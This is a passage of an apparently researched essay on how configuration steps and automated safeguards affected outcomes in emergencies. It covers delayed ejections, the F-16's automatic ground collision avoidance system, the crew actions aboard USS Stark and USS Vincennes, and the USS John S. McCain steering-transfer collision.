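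Some pilots had good reasons to delay ejecting. Several accident reports described pilots who stayed in the aircraft to steer it away from houses. In at least one case, a pilot over cold water without a protective suit waited until he could eject over land. Others were probably trying to fix the fault. Miles also repeats an earlier author's list of possible motives, including fear of stigma and the excessive praise that pilots receive for bringing a damaged aircraft home.

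Crew members with 500 to 1,500 flight hours were late least often, at 39%, compared with 59% of those with less experience and 60% of those with more. Miles suggests that veterans had become complacent, but he did not measure complacency, and they might equally have waited because they had saved damaged aircraft before. The difference for the least experienced was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for the cause of the emergency.

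Miles classified the cases himself using judgement, and the reports did not always make clear when a pilot had lost control. An independent check of 37 cases agreed with him 95% of the time, so 55% is probably about right as the share of people who broke the altitude rule. It does not measure how many seconds they lost or how many of them died.

The altitude rule is a form of presetting, because a pilot who has decided on the ground to eject at 10,000 feet if he is out of control has less to decide in the air. Miles argues that such rules have to be simple and unambiguous to work under pressure. The crews in his study had trained on minimum altitudes, and over half still went below them. Some aircraft with several seats eject everyone when one person pulls the handle, so the others don't have to decide, but they depend on whoever decides first.

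### How the F-16 recovers by itself

An unconscious pilot cannot follow an altitude rule. The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for such cases. It prevents crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or reacts too late. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

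Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which did not help if the pilot was unconscious. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive false warnings as these systems' main limitation, because pilots soon learned to ignore them.

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out how Auto GCAS works. The computer repeats these calculations throughout the flight:

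1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude and predicts the path of an escape that starts now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to level the wings, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. It allows for the aircraft's weight, its load and the thrust available.
2. It scans a stored digital map of the terrain around the expected path. It sorts the elevation points by distance and keeps the highest in each band, which reduces the landscape to a simple profile.
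3. It compares the escape path with the profile, allowing for errors in both, and checks that its own data are sound.
4. If the escape path is about to run out of room, the autopilot takes control and flies the manoeuvre.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

The system compares the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow in an escape maneuver. Even if the aircraft is diving straight at a mountain, the system does not act as long as a later pull-up would still clear it. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches, so a conscious pilot can see it coming.

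The system required no additional sensors. By 2009 a modified F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of development. Skoog credits the system with saving the test aircraft in 1995.

### Why it waits

The designers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because an automatic system that takes over on false information can itself cause a crash, as the Boeing 737 MAX later showed. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing when it cannot establish that there is a real danger or that a manoeuvre would help. The designers therefore accepted that it would not prevent every crash.

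Auto GCAS waits before pulling up because fighter pilots fly low and dive toward the ground as part of their normal work. A system that pulled up whenever the ground was close would ruin attacks and could disorient the pilot. F-16 pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, which removes its protection.

The developers needed to know how late a competent pilot would pull up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests. Pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The tests gave the earliest time at which an automatic recovery would no longer annoy the pilot and the last time at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear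 the ground. The system has to act between these two times, and the developers called the interval the nuisance budget.

Aviation Today (2018) quotes Flynn, a test pilot who worked on the system, as giving a figure of 1.5 seconds. The reasoning is that a pilot who was conscious and knew where he was would have reacted by then. If he hasn't, he almost certainly won't, so taking control from him does little harm.

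The budget is in seconds because height alone is a poor guide to danger. An F-16 at 450 knots that pulls up at a steady 5 g loses about 1,270 feet before levelling out from a 45-degree dive, but only about 70 feet from a 10-degree dive. An extra 1.5 seconds before the pull-up adds about 800 feet in the steep dive and 200 in the shallow one, so the recovery has to start at roughly 2,070 feet in the first case and 270 in the second. The real heights would be greater, because these figures leave out the time needed to roll level and build up to 5 g. A system set to act at a fixed 2,070 feet would interrupt ordinary low-level flight, while one set to 270 feet would act far too late in the steep dive.

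Waiting this long leaves little room for error. Skoog's team measured how large the combined errors in navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot could be. In test runs toward the ground, they started with at least 4 seconds of spare reaction time and reduced it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew reached its comfort limit. Staff in a control room watched each run and could call for an abort.

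Because the system recovers the aircraft so late, pilot interference is also dangerous. Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so the testers at first let them override the system at any time. In NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, Skoog recalls that even a slight push in the wrong direction would send the aircraft below the minimum safe height. A disruption of 0.3 seconds could make it lose hundreds of feet. The testers therefore changed their minds about an unlimited override, although the F-16s in service still have an override function.

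Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. The pilots also liked that it flew the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training. The researchers also worried that pilots might trust the system too much. A pilot who expects it to save him may fly more aggressively, and the arrowheads show him how much further he can go. The test pilots had seen the system work many times, so their confidence is weak evidence of how a newcomer would treat it.

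### Saves and unwanted recoveries

The counts of aircraft saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official Air Force figure, which is undated, as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which sells the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli branch said "at least" that many had been saved when she announced a contract to equip Israel's F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

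Neither the laboratory nor the company gives a rule for what counts as a save. Each save depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In the case Lockheed Martin describes in most detail, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre. Video from the cockpit display shows the F-16 diving until the system rolled it level and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

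The pilot might have woken in time without Auto GCAS, as unconscious pilots sometimes do. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 without the system fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 after its pilot blacked out, and that he recovered when another pilot called him repeatedly over the radio. But Auto GCAS would not normally have acted at 6,000 feet if there was still ample room to pull up. Because it acts only when a second or two remains, a genuine automatic recovery is good evidence that a crash was close. The evidence that the system prevented a crash is weakest when a distracted pilot was just about to react.

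The FAA VAIL Project states that F-16s with Auto GCAS have had no crashes of the kind the system is meant to prevent. If so, that is stronger evidence than a list of saves, which depends on guessing whether each aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The often-quoted claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes reflects a design goal rather than a result from service, because according to Lyons and colleagues, the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of past accidents.

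The best data on unwanted recoveries come from flight tests. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. On the final flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering an unwarranted recovery. That account comes from an engineer who had worked on the design since 1989, and one flight by test pilots cannot establish a rate for ordinary squadrons. The result also depends on careful tuning. In researchers' tests, a version for light aircraft activated unnecessarily in more than 30% of flights, especially around airports.

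A perfect Auto GCAS could have helped many of the pilots in Miles's human-factors group, but it could not have corrected an engine failure or collision damage. In the 95 late cases in his other two groups, someone would still have had to pull the ejection handle.

Auto GCAS is nevertheless spreading. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two of its jet types. Taiwan has had to wait longer because engineers first had to adapt the analogue flight controls on its older F-16s. Taiwan lost pilots to blackouts in 2020 and 2022, and another of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026. Some former pilots argued that Auto GCAS might have prevented the recent losses. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the January crash on its absence, because the system needs data from the aircraft's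 mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

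## Warship combat crews under missile threat: USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On a warship, several people at separate consoles carry out the configuration steps, and one person's unfinished step can delay everyone else. The American warships USS Stark and USS Vincennes were both deployed to the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, when the two countries were attacking merchant ships. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate Stark with two missiles before the ship's crew had used any weapon or countermeasure, killing 37 sailors. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing about 290 people.

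### Eleven minutes on the Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack within weeks. The U.S. Navy (2018) released his report with many technical details blacked out. His team reconstructed the evening from testimony, logs and recorded radio traffic, and had to shift some recorded times by a minute to make them agree. The order of events is therefore more reliable than any short interval between them.

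An American radar aircraft had been following the Iraqi Mirage for about an hour, and another ship, USS Coontz, relayed the jet's position every few minutes. At about 2015 the Stark's captain visited the combat information center, where the crew tracked aircraft and controlled the weapons. He told the tactical action officer, who was in charge there, to watch the Mirage closely. The Stark's own radar picked it up at 2058. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, it was then 70 miles away.

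| Local time | Iraqi aircraft | Stark's crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2102 | Locks its radar on to the ship for several seconds | An operator predicts that it will pass within 4 miles |
| 2103 | 43 miles away | The operator asks to send a radio warning; the tactical action officer answers "No, wait" |
| 2105 | Turns toward the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 2107 | Fires the first missile | The tactical action officer sees the turn and starts giving orders |
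| 2108 | Fires the second missile | The crew sends two radio warnings, and a sailor goes outside to arm the chaff launchers |
| 2109 | First missile hits; the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later | A fire-control radar locks on to the aircraft |

When the tactical action officer reacted at 2107, every defence still needed at least one manual step.

| Defence | State at 2107 | Step still needed | State at impact |
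|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles | Standby | Change of mode | Standby |
| Chaff launchers, which release metal strips to mislead a missile's radar | Unarmed | Arming by hand outside, then firing from inside | Armed but not fired |
| First fire-control radar | Searching | Lock-on | Locked on to the aircraft, about 10 miles away |
| Second fire-control radar | Standby | Activation and lock-on | Standby |
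| Weapons control console | Unoccupied by its operator | Someone to sit down and initialize it | No weapon assigned |
| Anti-aircraft missiles and 76 mm gun | Available | An order to engage | No order given |

Several of these steps had to wait for one ensign, who was serving as both watch officer for the room and weapons control officer. The tactical action officer first told him to call the captain, so he rang the captain's cabin and then the bridge, but the captain was in neither place. He then went to the weapons console, where he had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get up from the seat. The technician who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 2050 without telling either officer. A colleague had sent someone to find him, but he was still away when the missiles hit.

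### Judgement and steps

The tactical action officer began to respond about nine minutes after radar contact, which left the crew about two minutes to carry out its manual steps before the first hit. He had assumed that the Mirage would fly past, as Iraqi aircraft usually did.

The chaff launchers give the clearest comparison because Sharp recorded that the sailor armed them in about 45 seconds. If the tactical action officer had sent him at 2103, when the radar operator asked to warn the aircraft, the launchers would have been ready about five minutes before impact. Sending him when the aircraft turned at 2105 would still have left about three minutes. The officer sent him at 2108, and the launchers were ready only seconds before the first missile hit. Misjudging the threat therefore caused a much longer delay than arming the launchers did.

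The steps needed to arm the launchers still mattered, because they left little chance to recover from a late decision. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that armed launchers could have produced a full chaff cloud within seconds, which might have worked even very late. Arming them in advance would have left the crew most of the last two minutes to use them, though it would not have helped anyone notice the turn sooner.

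Three days earlier, the Coontz's crew had done roughly that. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff. If the Stark's crew had started at the same distance, they would have had about five minutes before the first hit. The Mirage never turned toward the Coontz, so the encounter shows only that a crew had time to make these preparations, not that the defences would have stopped an Exocet, the type of missile that hit the Stark.

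The tactical action officer had some reason for his assumption. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraq was almost an ally, and shooting down one of its aircraft by mistake would have been a serious embarrassment. But briefing officers had warned the Stark's crew about indiscriminate attacks, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to defend themselves before they were hit.

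An attack seemed unlikely enough to justify holding fire, but the tactical action officer should still have sent a radio warning and armed the chaff. Both steps were reversible and would have had few consequences if the aircraft turned out to be harmless, yet he treated them as though they could wait for the same certainty as a missile launch.

The captain may also have thought some steps were already done. He believed the ship was in readiness condition III Yellow, while the tactical action officer and the ensign believed it was in III White. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the uninitialized weapons console to this misunderstanding. Presetting equipment only helps if the person relying on it knows which settings the crew has made.

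### Whether the defences would have worked

Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have met the threat without the ship having to take the first hit (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). There are reasons to be less certain.

The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the limit of the Phalanx's coverage. The ship held the same course, so changing the gun's mode without also turning the ship might not have been enough. The captain considered the Phalanx operational, but it had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March.

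The crew may not have had a clear warning of the missiles either. A lookout saw a bright light when the first one left the aircraft, but at first took it for something on the surface. He later called out an inbound missile, and his warning reached the combat information center but not the tactical action officer. Neither operator of the equipment that detected hostile radars saw a missile warning. The main operator had switched off the audible alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him. In trials three days before the attack, other American ships sometimes lost track of simulated Exocets.

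It is also unclear how many lives a very late response would have saved. The U.S. Naval Institute blames the casualties on the second missile, against which the chaff would have had at least 20 more seconds to work. The U.S. Navy report found that the first missile did more damage, even though its warhead failed to explode, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship. Diverting only the second missile would therefore probably not have saved all 37 of those who died.

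### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

After the Stark attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. Their superiors stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) also describes intelligence warnings to crews that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and that analysts expected some unusual attack around the Fourth of July.

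On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and had entered Iranian waters. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 0647 Greenwich time, on a route that led toward the ship. The Vincennes detected it at once, 47 miles away. Seven minutes and five seconds later, the captain decided to fire.

The captain of the Vincennes learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before he fired, and was busy with the gunboats for much of that time. At 0650 one of the ship's two main guns jammed. To keep the other one pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center.

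At 0651, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the crew reported an approaching F-14 and said they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The regional commander agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. They repeated their warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies and received no reply. At 20 miles the captain held his fire, partly because his crew had detected no fighter radar. He turned the firing key at 0654:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner after another 21 seconds.

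Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had better evidence than Sharp. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that linked its radar, computers and missiles. The Aegis tapes recorded what many of the consoles displayed and which buttons their operators pressed. They did not record the actions of the captain, the tactical action officer or the captain's air-warfare adviser, so Fogarty had to rely mainly on testimony for those three.

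### How an airliner became a fighter

The mistaken identification may have begun with a setting that an operator had to change by hand. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. The airliner's transponder answered with code 6760 in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use, and the ship's main system recorded only this reply. But at 0650 the identification supervisor saw a military code on a separate display. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code, and he announced a possible F-14.

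Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the supervisor may have attached the code of a military aircraft at the Bandar Abbas airfield to the airliner. The supervisor had first set his display to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and he had to keep adjusting this setting because it did not follow the selected aircraft as it moved. If he left it where it was, he may have picked up the military aircraft's signal. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day made receiving such a distant signal more plausible, but Fogarty could not confirm where the code came from.

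Another check also misled the crew. When the aircraft first appeared, the supervisor looked at the timetable of commercial flights, but according to Crowe, the aircraft had taken off 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure. An officer still stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged him by raising a hand.

As the aircraft came closer, several crew members also reported or remembered its altitude wrongly.

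| Time and distance | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported at the time or recalled later |
|---|---|---|
| 0650, 34 miles | Civilian-type transponder reply only | Identification supervisor: a military code used by F-14s |
| 0652, 25 to 20 miles | Climbing past 9,000 feet | A radar tracker: descending after reaching 12,000 feet |
| 0653, 15 miles | 11,000 feet | An aircraft controller: 7,700 feet |
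| 0654, 12 miles | Over 12,000 feet and climbing, at 380 knots | Identification supervisor: 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots |

These men's equipment was working. The officer who coordinated information about air contacts was the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending, which he called out over the internal voice circuit whenever there was a break in the talk. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a threat rejects information that does not fit. The coordinator already believed that the aircraft was an F-14 flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings, and a descent would have fit that belief.

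A reused track number may also have confused the crew, whether or not they were under stress. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. When the nearby frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, the system merged the two tracks and kept 4131. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one console on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, about 65 knots too fast. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, since the timeline does not show either man looking at the wrong track.

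Memory may also have distorted the later accounts. The airliner had passed through 7,800 feet while climbing, and some witnesses may have attached that altitude to a later moment. But this cannot explain the calls of a falling altitude that others heard before the ship fired its missiles.

#### A check that would have taken seconds

The large screen in front of the captain showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. An operator had to select the aircraft and read its altitude from a small numerical display at a console. The captain did not normally use his own numerical display because he thought his operators read theirs better than he could.

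He relied instead on an adviser beside him, an experienced air-warfare officer who also had to handle the ship's main radio link to the regional commander. The adviser accepted reports that the aircraft was descending without checking them. General George Crist, the regional commander-in-chief, wrote that a quick look at the display directly in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports criticism of a Commander Lustig for passing information to the captain without adequately verifying it.

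Between 20 and 30 seconds passed from the first report of a descent to the decision to fire. That was enough time for an operator to compare two on-screen altitude readings a few seconds apart and find out whether the aircraft was climbing.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much this would have changed. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. The captain also had to consider an unanswered warning, a closing aircraft and a surface battle. Crowe was right about the danger, but he undervalued a steady climb as evidence of the kind of aircraft. Airliners climb after takeoff, so a report of a climb would have made the officer's suggestion of a commercial flight harder to dismiss.

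Aboard the Sides, about 18 miles away, crew members saw the aircraft climb, and two remembered identifying it as a civilian flight. The captain of the Sides judged that it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. His task was easier, since the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not fighting gunboats. Still, his judgement shows that someone could look at the available data without concluding that the aircraft was attacking.

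### The wrong buttons

Press accounts say an operator on the Vincennes repeatedly pressed the wrong keys while preparing to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense report confirms this from the ship's tapes.

The operator was the anti-air warfare coordinator, a different man from the captain's adviser. Before the ship could fire, he had to authorize the engagement and choose a weapon. His console displayed "SELECT WEAPON", and the correct response was a button labelled "STANDARD MISSILE". The tapes show him doing the following:

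1. He pressed "ENGAGE", and the console displayed "SELECT WEAPON" again.
2. He pressed "ASSIGN" and then "ENGAGE", with the same result each time.
3. He pressed "ENGAGE" twice more and still got the same message.
4. Three seconds after the captain turned the firing key, he pressed "STANDARD MISSILE", and the console accepted the order.

These five wrong presses look more like mode errors than slips of the finger, because "ENGAGE" and "ASSIGN" were valid commands at other steps in the sequence. Crist described the coordinator as inexperienced and qualified only through on-the-job training. The captain had moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat, which left the less experienced man to operate the firing sequence.

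A second operator, the missile system supervisor, pressed another button 23 times before the captain turned the key, to request a radar to guide the missiles. The system would not grant the request until the coordinator or the identification supervisor had authorized it, so he was pressing the correct button too early. Adding his presses to the coordinator's would greatly exaggerate the number of wrong keys.

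It is harder to say how much delay the mistakes caused. The coordinator made them during roughly the last half minute before the captain turned the key, when the captain had not yet given the final order. Only the last three seconds clearly fell between that order and the correct press. Three seconds could have mattered against a real attacker, since an aircraft flying at 380 knots covers about a third of a mile in that time.

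### Why faster firing would not have saved the airliner

The Vincennes crew had misidentified an airliner, and the later steps carried that error forward. If the coordinator had pressed the right button immediately, the missiles could have launched slightly sooner and hit the same airliner. Removing steps would have helped this crew carry out a mistake, whereas on the Stark it would have helped a crew that had finally recognized a real attack.

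The Vincennes had safeguards against an accidental launch. The captain had to turn a key, the coordinator had to authorize the engagement and select a weapon, and the missile system supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order. These steps made it unlikely that the ship would fire unintentionally or at an aircraft other than the one selected. But they did not test whether the selected aircraft was a fighter, so they could catch almost no misidentifications, however carefully the crew performed them.

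A faster firing sequence could have helped indirectly, by giving the captain more time to decide. He wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, so that he would have time for a second shot. If the missiles had left 2 seconds after the key was turned instead of 17, he could have spent another 15 seconds checking the altitude or listening to the officer who suspected a commercial flight, and still launched at the same distance. But the crew had already spent 20 to 30 seconds repeating the false report without checking it, so another 15 seconds might have made no difference.

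Slowing the sequence down would have been an equally poor remedy. The crew did not use the 17 seconds after the key turned to reconsider, and a longer delay would have left the ship more exposed to a real attack. A useful confirmation step would have required the adviser to check one fact that could prove the decision wrong, such as whether the aircraft was descending. Crowe made a similar recommendation, that the adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm important reports, especially ones that change the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain fires.

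One of the two Phalanx guns that formed the Vincennes's last line of defence was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting that kept it from firing on its own, so the crew had already made the mode change that the Stark's gun still needed. This compromise between readiness and restraint made sense for a weapon that has only seconds to act, but it could not help the crew identify an aircraft 20 miles away.

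### Redesigned displays and the TADMUS program

Crowe and Crist wanted changes beyond the firing sequence. Crowe recommended separating crucial information from other data and putting it on the large screens, and he suggested examining a way to label an aircraft "ascending" or "descending". Crist proposed testing how stress affected crews on modern warships and measuring human performance in simulated battles.

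In 1990 the Office of Naval Research began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program, largely in response to the Vincennes incident. Some of its researchers worked on team training. Others, including Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues in San Diego, designed a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

Early tests with existing displays had shown that even experienced officers sometimes lost track of the situation. The prototype therefore did some of the remembering and comparing for them. It plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so that an officer could see a climb or descent without comparing numbers. It also showed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, the planned responses, and when the crew should carry them out. A ranked list showed which contacts needed attention first.

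The altitude plot directly addressed the problem on the Vincennes. The panel of planned responses would have been more useful on the Stark, where it could have shown the tactical action officer that a warning was due while the aircraft was still far away. The prototype mainly reduced the time needed to detect a threat and decide what to do. The crew still had to carry out the steps themselves, including arming the launchers and operating the weapons.

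Morrison's group tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced Navy officers. The teams worked through simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, in which they had to track many contacts and judge which were dangerous. They used the existing displays either alone or with the prototype. The researchers recorded how often the officers asked for clarification, which critical contacts they identified early and what they did to defend the ship.

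With the prototype, the teams needed significantly fewer conversations to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. The participants were the kind of officers who would use the display at sea, and the researchers concluded that they understood the situation better with it.

More defensive actions would have been an improvement on the Stark, but the Vincennes shot down an airliner, so more actions are not always better. A display that makes officers act sooner could also make them act against more harmless aircraft. To test whether it prevents this mistake, researchers would need to count wrongful engagements as well as missed threats, over enough trials to detect a rare event. Eight teams are too few to estimate reliably how often an experienced crew would shoot down an airliner.

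Officers in the simulator also expected something to happen during the session, whereas the Stark's crew had reason to expect another uneventful flight. The simulator officers faced no risk of dying or killing anyone. A display that helps alert officers sort through a crowded picture may be less useful to a watch that has stopped expecting an attack. For a frightened crew, it still depends on someone looking at the plot before repeating what a colleague has shouted.

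## Touchscreen steering on USS John S. McCain

Configuration steps can also create an emergency. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain were moving control of the propellers from one touchscreen to the next and moved control of the steering as well without noticing. About three minutes later, the destroyer turned in front of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

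The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found nothing wrong with the steering and concluded that the crew had steering control available the whole time (*Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, 2019).

### A safeguard the captain had switched off

The helm and lee helm were neighboring stations at one console on the McCain's bridge. The sailor at the helm could control both steering and speed, or leave the speed to a colleague at the lee helm. In 2016 the Navy installed a new Integrated Bridge and Navigation System on the ship, which put these controls on touchscreens. Miller, Rose and colleagues at ProPublica report that the Navy wanted the system partly because it let as few as three sailors run a destroyer's bridge.

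In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press buttons to transfer steering from one to the other. In backup manual mode, the system automatically offered control to every other station, and any of them could take it without the helmsman's agreement. The designers allowed this so that, if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere in the ship could steer without waiting for a response from the crew there.

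The second button press was a confirmation step. Waiting for it could be disastrous if the helmsman were dead, but it took almost no time when the two sailors sat side by side. The McCain entered the strait with an intact and crowded bridge, but it was in backup manual mode, which did not require the confirmation because it was meant for a wrecked bridge.

The McCain's captain had chosen backup manual steering because he distrusted the automated functions. The system had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them about the steering and quickly fixed, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to examine it. At about 04:35, after another false alarm, he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual. Soule notes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* that the Navy's written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal mode, but that crews on the McCain and similar ships commonly used the backup.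 The captain told investigators that other captains preferred it too.

The touchscreens probably encouraged this habit. According to a Navy review quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, the steering display was "so dense that it was unusable", so sailors automatically switched to the alternate mode. If so, the cluttered screen contributed to the accident before anyone pressed a wrong button, by leading crews to avoid the mode with the safeguard.

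### From the order to the impact

At 05:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time. The helmsman had taken over for a few minutes so that another sailor could get a meal. The captain told him to keep steering and assigned the throttles to a second sailor at the lee helm. Nobody had planned the change, and the helmsman could remember making such a change only once or twice.

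Soule's *HRO 9i Collision at Sea* reconstructs the scene from the official reports. The McCain was overtaking the tanker in the dark at twice its speed, less than 2,000 yards away, with several other ships nearby. The officers on the bridge were trying to judge the traffic from a nearly continuous stream of reports.

To carry out the short spoken order, the sailors had to transfer control of the two propellers one at a time through a drop-down menu. The transfer also unlinked the throttles, which had moved together until then. To link them again, which sailors call ganging, someone had to tick a box.

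GlobalSpec and Professional Mariner both give times from the NTSB report:

| Time | What happened to the controls | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Steering moved from the helm to the lee helm | The rudders went from 3 degrees right to center |
| About 05:21 | The left propeller moved to the lee helm; the helmsman reported a loss of steering | Began a slow turn to the left |
| About 05:22 | The right propeller moved to the lee helm; the lee helmsman then slowed only the left one | Turned left faster |
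| From 05:23 | Steering switched between the bridge and a compartment near the stern over 26 seconds | The rudders briefly swung left |
| Last half minute or so | Sailors at the stern held the steering and turned the rudders 15 degrees right | Kept moving across the tanker's path |
| 05:23:58 | | The tanker's bow hit the left side |

Miller and colleagues place the helmsman's report at 05:20:39, the moment steering control moved to another station. GlobalSpec's later time is more plausible, because the helmsman needed a few seconds to notice the problem. The crew then had about three minutes before the collision. At its original 18 knots, the McCain would have covered a nautical mile in 200 seconds, and the tanker was about a third of a mile off its left side.

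According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder to stay on course. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudders centered themselves and the ship drifted left, beginning the turn.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down, and the lee helmsman reduced power on his screen. Because the throttles were not linked, only the left propeller slowed, to 44 revolutions per minute, while the right one stayed at 87. The uneven thrust made the ship's turn much sharper. The lee helmsman took 68 seconds to slow the right propeller too. He remembered ticking the box to link the throttles, but the Navy and the NTSB both concluded that they had stayed unlinked.

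Nobody has established who transferred the steering. The three sailors at the console all denied touching any control that could have done it. The system's logs showed no malfunction, and the NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm station had probably taken the steering, which didn't require the helmsman's agreement. Two of the three sailors were trying to transfer the throttles at the time, so a menu error is the most likely explanation, but investigators reached that explanation by elimination.

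### How the crew came to believe the steering had failed

The helmsman tested his wheel by turning it slightly left and then slightly right. The ship did not respond, so he called out a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do. The wheel would have felt the same to him whether a fault had disconnected it from the rudders or the next station had control.

Both screens showed which station controlled the steering. Miller and colleagues describe the indicator as a small box of green text, slightly larger than 12-point type. Neither sailor realized that the man at the lee helm was in control. After 63 alerts in a month, a steering failure must also have seemed believable.

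The captain was also puzzled, because a different instrument showed the rudders at zero while the ship turned hard to the left. The propeller readings explained the turn, and NTSB investigators could see these readings from almost anywhere on the bridge of a similar destroyer. Nobody on the McCain noticed the mismatch between the propellers for more than a minute. Everyone was looking for a steering fault rather than a problem with the engines.

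A prominent label such as "STEERING AT LEE HELM" would probably have helped more than another alarm, because the crew detected the problem quickly but misdiagnosed it, then spent nearly all of the available time on the wrong problem.

### One button and the steps after it

Pressing a large red button on the console would have returned steering to the helm, and this was the first step of the ship's emergency procedure. Remembering the button, reaching for it and pressing it would take about two seconds, based on keystroke-level times for office computers. The crew would likely have avoided the collision if they had pressed it when they first thought they had lost steering, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

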